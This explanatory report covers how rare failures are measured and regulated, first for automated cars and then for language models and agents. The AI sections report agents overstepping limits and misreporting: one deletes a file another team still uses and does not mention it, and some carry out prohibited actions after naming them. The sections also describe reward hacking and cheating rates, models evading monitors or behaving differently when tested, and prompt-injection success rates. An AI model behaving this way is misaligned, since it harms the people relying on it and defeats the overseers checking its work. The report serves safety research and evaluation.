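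The developer then has to monitor whether the argument still holds after release. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the car illegally passes at most one in 100,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet meets 20,000 such buses a month. If the claim is true, the chance of two or more violations in a month is less than 2%, so two violations would be good evidence against it, even if no child was hurt. Such monitoring can reveal a problem long before the death rate does, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to measure.

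UL 4600's main weakness is its flexibility. Koopman and Widen explain that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it. A company could argue carefully that it meets a safety goal that the public would reject.

| Standard | Current edition | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Harm without a malfunction |
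| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | AI components |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety case for the whole system |

A more recent document, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it exempts any system already in operation or under development when it came out, including the robotaxis then on the road.

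### US law

The US federal government doesn't approve cars before companies sell them. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set tests for specific features such as brakes and mirrors. Koopman and Widen point out that these tests mostly don't cover automated driving. A company whose car passes them doesn't have to show the federal government that its automated driving system rarely kills people, although some states, including California, require permits.

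NHTSA's main power is to seek a recall after release if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, usually by identifying a pattern of dangerous events. It hasn't historically weighed such defects against a vehicle's overall record. For example, Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 because its vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes, even though the incidents had injured nobody and the fleet's injury crash rate was far below that of human drivers.

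The approach can also miss dangerous cars. Koopman notes that a car can have the worst crash rate on the road and still escape a recall if nobody can identify a specific defect.

NHTSA (2026) has also asked for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect crash reports from ADS operators, with shorter requirements focused on safety-critical information. Although these reports don't include mileage, they are the main federal source of evidence about rare events.

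Federal regulators made several changes in 2026, most of which ease deployment:

- In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. The stopping distance requirements would stay. On the same day it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).
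- In July, it exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.
- It also began funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first ADS performance standards, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes.
- In September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that promises continued recalls and crash reporting. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) stresses that it creates no binding obligations.

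The Zoox exemption gives NHTSA unusual control over an ADS. The agency can decide where and how the cars operate and allow more as the technology matures, much like the staged approach of confidence bootstrapping.

A general performance rule is further away. The White House budget office, OMB, lists a planned regulation on assessing ADS performance, but the first step would be to ask the public how to assess it. NHTSA hopes eventually to have repeatable tests of driving skills, along with measures that predict and track safety outcomes.

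In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to certify their own systems against a safety case. It would also let a company deploy up to 90,000 vehicles that don't meet existing standards, up from 2,500 now. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 in February, and by May it was waiting for the full committee, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). A rival Senate bill would make companies define an operational design domain (ODD) and forbid them to operate outside it.

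The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law to require an argument for an ADS's safety, but its crash-reporting rules would miss many warning signs. According to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026), a report would be required after a death, an injury requiring hospital transport, an airbag deployment, a vehicle being towed, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything would not trigger a report.

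### UN, EU and UK rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes requirements for an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring after release and a device that records safety data. Manufacturers also have to prepare a safety case and test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

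The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but it doesn't automatically become US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country has to start its own process to adopt some or all of the regulation, and can notify the forum if it finds that it can't.

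The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. As of December 2026 it is not in force, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect within about a month.

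Both versions rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs). An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, and there is no preferred method. They might use crash statistics for a suitable group of drivers or a model of how a competent and careful driver behaves.

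Waymo has published an example of the second method, using a model driver that is sober, alert and always watching the road. In a 2022 study, Waymo simulated 16 situations from real fatal crashes, putting the model and Waymo's software in the place of the road user who had to respond. The model avoided 10 of the collisions and the software avoided 12. Sixteen cases are too few to show which is the better driver. Koopman objects that the model reacts only once a conflict is visible, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down near a chaotic crowd.

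The European Union has had binding rules since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk, for occupants and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. It also requires, for example, that an automated driving system travelling at up to 60 km/h avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at normal walking speed.

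Manufacturers must generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including edge cases, and the scenarios shouldn't be limited to values in existing databases. Manufacturers must also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The criterion suggested in a footnote is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is less than a third of the US road death rate, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

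By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 30 miles per hour, that is 900 million miles, more than three times Waymo's published record to June 2026. But the rate is only indicative. The regulation lets manufacturers use other measures and methods and doesn't require them to drive that far before approval.

The EU also limits how quickly the evidence can build up, because its scheme for driverless vehicles lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting this limit, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. If a company registered 1,500 robotaxis at the start of each year and ran each for 10 hours a day, it would take almost three years to log 30 million hours.

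In November, European Parliament committees backed a draft under which member states would recognise each other's authorisations for automated vehicles. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that the full parliament expected to vote on its negotiating position in December, so the change is not yet law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark as the UN. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter benchmark than the safety of the average driver. If it were set at the US death rate excluding alcohol-related crashes, for example, a fleet would have to drive about 360 million miles without a death to show that it was safer, compared with 250 million for the overall US rate. The government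 planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Benchmark | Evidence about rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recalls | In force | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk | None before release; patterns of incidents afterwards |
| EU regulation | In force for limited numbers | No more overall risk than manual driving | Critical scenarios and an acceptance criterion; no fixed test distance |
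| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January | Competent and careful driver | Safety case, three kinds of testing, and monitoring |
| UK Act of 2024 | Passed, with full effect planned for 2027 | Careful and competent driver | Depends on the safety principles and later rules |

The EU and UN rules come closest to requiring evidence about rare events, but neither requires a manufacturer to prove a low death rate statistically before release. Such a requirement would probably keep every new system off the road, because of the distance a system would have to drive to meet it.

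### The case for early release

Even perfect evidence about the death rate wouldn't settle which rate is acceptable. The simplest criterion is *positive risk balance*, under which an ADS is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves produced the best-known estimate of how many more people would die under a stricter standard. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their work. They modelled US road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly automated cars would spread and improve. Two of their scenarios run to 2070.

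| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saved more lives in the long term under all 500 sets of assumptions, and in most cases in the near term too.

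Nearly all of the benefit comes from later improvement. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 5% of US miles in 2024, they would have saved about 200 lives. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have saved about 28,000. The argument for early release therefore depends on whether it makes the cars improve or spread sooner, and a long tail of rare situations would slow the improvement.

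By the same arithmetic, if a terrible crash caused a public backlash that delayed the whole transition by a year, about 28,000 more people would eventually die, as many as would be saved in 140 years at the early rate. Kalra acknowledged this danger and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

RAND disclosed that one researcher's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company developing automated vehicles, and reported that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and consumers couldn't in fact buy such a car in 2020.

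### What a better average can hide

Koopman and University of Miami law professor Widen accept that automated cars should do no worse than human drivers overall, but they object to using this as the only test. In a report for Germany's transport ministry, the idea came with other conditions, including a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics.

Automated cars could lower the average death rate and still drive negligently. Koopman imagines that they replace every human driver in the United States and that deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. The example shows that people would reject some outcomes despite 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

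A human driver who knowingly runs a red light and hits a child is negligent, even if their record is excellent. Koopman argues that an ADS shouldn't behave in ways for which a human driver could lose their licence. A fleet complicates this comparison, because thousands of cars share one "driver", and nobody has settled how many violations that driver should be allowed.

An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. None of the incidents definitively harmed anyone. The count shows that the burden can fall unevenly even when the city as a whole benefits, though it doesn't establish on its own that robotaxis behaved worse there, because the district also has some of the city's busiest emergency services.

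Rare severe losses are the third problem, because an average contains no trace of a shared fault that hasn't yet caused a crash.

A fleet can also be unsafe without having an identifiable defect. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous, but US recall law might not apply because no single fault would justify a recall. This fleet would fail a test based on positive risk balance. The fleet that killed children in crosswalks would pass that test but would be subject to recall.

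The EU's definition of unreasonable risk merges the two tests, because it compares overall risk with that of manual driving. The crosswalk fleet would pass that comparison but still fail other clauses of the regulation, which require an ADS to obey traffic rules and not to prioritize its occupants' lives over those of people outside the vehicle.

### A fleet with fewer deaths but more dead pedestrians

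A less extreme example shows how the dispute could arise in practice. In a hypothetical city, human drivers are involved in crashes that kill 100 people a year. Automated cars then take over all the driving, and the distance driven stays the same.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 15 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 35 |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | 15 | 10 |
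| Total | 100 | 60 |

Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 40%. The fleet is acceptable under positive risk balance, because 40 more people would die each year without it, but it violates a rule that no group may face a substantially higher risk.

Giving pedestrian deaths extra weight would change the first verdict only if each one counted at least as much as five other deaths, because the fleet causes 10 more pedestrian deaths and 50 fewer others. Koopman opposes such weights because they let a large gain for one group offset a loss for another. He proposes separate minimum requirements instead, and a fleet would have to meet all of them. They include positive risk balance, careful driving, obedience to road rules and no substantial transfer of risk.

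But separate requirements need more evidence. If the underlying pedestrian death rate hadn't changed, the city would still see 35 or more pedestrian deaths by chance in about 3% of years, so one such year would be fairly strong evidence of a problem. A fleet that drove only 5% of the city's miles would need 20 years to collect as much data.

Smaller groups, such as children near schools, would take longer still to assess. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a regulator tested 20 groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% even if the fleet had harmed none of the groups. Injuries and traffic violations are common enough to give earlier evidence, though they may not predict deaths.

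The city also has choices besides accepting or banning the fleet. If most of the extra pedestrian deaths happened on fast roads at night, the operator could slow its cars on those roads at night, or keep them off, until it had fixed the cause. This might keep much of the benefit for everyone else.

### The replies, and Waymo's release criteria

Supporters of early release can reply that every added requirement may cause delay, and that delay also kills people, including pedestrians and children. They can also point out that the shift of risk in the example is hypothetical. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than the human benchmark. If a fleet is safer for every group, positive risk balance and a ban on risk transfer don't conflict.

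That record is stronger evidence against the objection about pedestrian injuries than against the one about negligence or rare disasters. It covers one company and doesn't measure how often cars block ambulances. In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Mondaq.

One of Koopman's requirements is that automated cars not make the transport system as a whole less safe, for example by drawing passengers away from buses or increasing the total distance driven. A reader commented under his essay that extra trips also have value, and that society accepts some risk in exchange for mobility. A robotaxi company has limited control over whether people take the bus, so this requirement may suit a city's transport policy better than a decision about one software release.

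Once a fleet meets every minimum requirement, Koopman sees no reason to delay its release while its developers improve it further. He therefore disagrees with supporters of early release mainly about which requirements to set and how strict to make them.

Waymo's published criteria have moved partway towards his position. Koopman and Widen described positive risk balance as the main criterion in the company's public statements about safety. But *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, sets out a broader review for approving new software. Besides predicted collision risk, the review covers severe outcomes, obedience to road rules, behaviour around vulnerable road users and cars that obstruct traffic.

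Outsiders can't tell how demanding this review is because Waymo hasn't published the thresholds or the results for each release. The paper appeared in May 2025. That August, Waymo released software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. If that release went through this review, it missed a violation of a basic traffic law that protects children.

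## Rare failures in language models and other AI systems

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also have failures that are too rare to show up in a test but happen every day in use. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million and receives a billion requests a day, it gives about 1,000 harmful answers a day.

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of its answers are harmful. At a billion requests a day, that would still allow nearly three million harmful answers.

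A developer can generate three million answers much more cheaply than a robotaxi company can drive three million miles. But somebody has to judge each answer, and the test requests have to resemble the ones that users will send.

### How small rates add up over a long task

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as editing files and running programs. If each step has a probability p of a serious mistake and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is

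1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Mistakes per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To finish 99% of 1,000-step tasks without a mistake, an agent can make only about one mistake in 100,000 steps.

In practice, one mistake doesn't always ruin a task. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, for example when a program they have written fails a test. Mistakes can also cluster, which leaves fewer tasks with any mistakes at the same average rate. If an agent averaged one mistake per 1,000 steps and its mistakes were independent, 63% of 1,000-step tasks would contain at least one. If each misunderstanding instead caused mistakes in ten steps, fewer than 10% of tasks would contain any. Copies of the same model would probably share the misunderstanding, as cars in a fleet do.

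### Redwood Research's attempt to train failures away

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to reduce the rate of such failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used the artificial task of continuing a story without injuring any character. One network wrote the next sentence, and a second, the classifier, rejected it if it seemed to describe an injury. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

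*Adversarial training* means searching for inputs on which a network fails and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and a language model paraphrased them to produce more. The contractors then got a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After the training, the average time they needed to find a new miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

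The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test set of 100,033 passages, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries before the training and two after it. With two misses, the 95% range for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could easily have failed to detect a large improvement.

Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold, which also made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless passages. That is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a car that braked for a quarter of harmless scenes would be useless.

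### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that random sampling was too inefficient to measure such low failure rates. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center looked for a more efficient method, using tiny language models with one to four layers.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Wu and Hilton gave the models random strings of a fixed type, such as English words in random order, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of these tokens to be the top choice even once.

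One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search having favored them. It fails if the search finds no such input. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find one. It records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach levels that produce the token.

The more elaborate version splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme once in 10,000 runs. The runs would contain six or seven examples of each extreme, but almost certainly none of both together. About 43 of the combinations would have both, which gives an estimated probability of one in 100 million. This estimate is right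 only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate, but they had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) left out this adjustment, which nobody could make for a risk whose true size is unknown. Without it, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation performed best among the older methods, although its estimates tended to be too high.

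Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the internal states. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They found that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Someone checking for a catastrophic risk may prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied complete answers from larger models. They sent five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and generated 10,000 answers to each.

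| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up too. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The rate of 17.9% for Olmo suggests that such mistakes were no more common than about one in 50,000. They probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge made more of them on that model's answers.

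To estimate these risks with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding numbers to its internal state. They used the unsafe version's answers for importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a similar method that changes the model's weights instead.

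Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million. With the riskiest rewording, it was 28%. Ten thousand ordinary answers are too few to confirm the first figure, which would be too low if the unsafe version rarely produced some kinds of harmful answer. Ordinary sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings soon led to harmful answers.

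### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to predict failures that a small test doesn't reveal. They call the chance that one answer to a given request shows some unwanted behaviour the request's *elicitation probability*. Their method forecasts the highest such probability among n requests:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
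2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n.

Extreme value theory predicts a straight line for many distributions. In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of test requests have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, the absolute value of ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line holds, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests.

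| Requests | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few requests at the top. If the second test figure had been one in 30,000, the last line would be about one in 310.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must account for much of the average error. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all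 the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model to compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates and found them reliable for unseen requests. But they randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the simulated deployment, so the unseen requests probably closely resembled the tested ones.

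### How often agents cheat

Some agent failures are common enough to count directly. One is *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without properly doing the task. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing reward hacking rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

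| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Faisal also says that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so the lowest rate is probably based on a handful of runs.

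TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". An agent with 100 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat at least once on 55% of days if it took 0.8% of them, and on 98% of days if it took 4.1%. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities than these scenarios.

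The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% chance of cheating, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests without prompting any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules, but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. AISI considers its results lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. It also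 warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often.

None of these rates measures how often catastrophes happen. Crash records show how many injury crashes human drivers have for each fatal one, but nobody has a comparable ratio for estimating the number of catastrophes agents will cause from the number of small cheats.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Cheating can start in training, when the reward doesn't quite match what the developers want. Developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human ratings to score answers. Its score U is the answer's true value V plus an error X:

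U = V + X

A language model trained only to raise U might drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, usually based on the *KL divergence*:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and P(x) is the new model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. A new model can give the same answers as before nearly all the time but, very occasionally, give one with an enormous error. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high and its divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the true value of its answers is no higher than before.

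Suppose the original model's errors follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1. Each row of the table shows a different way to raise the average reward by 10, by making answers with extreme errors more common.

| Errors made more common | Their new share of answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0006 |
| Above 10 million | 0.00005% | 0.000008 |

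If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, raising the average reward by 10 through errors alone would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, and that a reward with an upper limit would prevent it. They also proved that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. But independence is probably unrealistic. Earlier researchers found that optimising too much against a reward model made answers worse, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to a link between error and true value.

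They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a normal distribution, but its scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for answers that this model overrated. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This is decent evidence about those two models, but samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than one in 30,000, and other reward models may differ.

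An agent can learn to cheat even when its reward has no heavy tail. Many agents learn from automatic checks. If a check only passes or fails an answer, the reward has an upper limit, but an agent can still learn to pass the check without doing the task.

### Comparing networks with human drivers

A common argument that neural networks are unreliable compares their error rate per decision with that of human drivers. Americans drive about 100 million miles per death. If they make 100 decisions a mile, they make one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, so they are right 99.99999999% of the time. The argument puts a very good network's reliability at 99.997%, which matches three misses in Ziegler and colleagues' 100,033 passages. By these figures, human drivers are about 300,000 times as reliable.

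The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on what counts as one decision.

| One decision is | Decisions per mile | Decisions per death |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-mile trip | 0.1 | 10 million |
| A hundredth of a mile | 100 | 10 billion |
| A second, at 30 mph | 120 | 12 billion |
| A camera frame, at 30 frames a second and 30 mph | 3,600 | 360 billion |

The network's failure rate depends just as much on which passages are counted. Three misses in all 100,033 passages is a rate of about one in 33,000, but only 2,447 of those passages contained an injury, and among these the rate is about one in 800.

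The comparison also counts every mistake by the network but only a driver's fatal ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, they have a police-reported crash about once in 53 million decisions, and they make many more mistakes that never lead to a crash. Waymo's robotaxis rely on neural networks that presumably make far more than one mistake in 10 billion outputs, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

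### Why language models have no equivalent of a death rate

Road safety has a common unit of exposure, the mile, but language models have none. Their failures can be counted per token, request, step or task, and a request can be a one-line question or a day's work for an agent. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and each task takes 1,000 steps, a company could report its failure rate as one in 1,000 tasks or one in a million steps.

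There is also no agreed human baseline. Suppose a restaurant chain serves 70 million customers a day, and one employee a year makes the news for shouting slurs at a customer. If one in ten such incidents makes the news, employees do this to one customer in 2.6 billion. If one in 1,000 does, the rate is one in 26 million. A developer who wanted a chatbot to be no more offensive than the staff wouldn't know which rate to aim for.

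Users may also look for failures on purpose, whereas few road users try to make a robotaxi crash. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found that a series of 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attacks were independent, about one in 640 attempts on Gemini would succeed, and an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk of such failures depends more on the number of attacks than on the number of ordinary requests.

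Finally, a capable model may behave differently during a test. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, which he described as a mainly theoretical problem until recently. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced their emissions when their software detected a test, but engineers had written that software deliberately. If an agent normally misbehaves in one run in 1,000, but never in the 90% of tests that it recognises, it will misbehave in only one test in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean test runs will show how it behaves in use.
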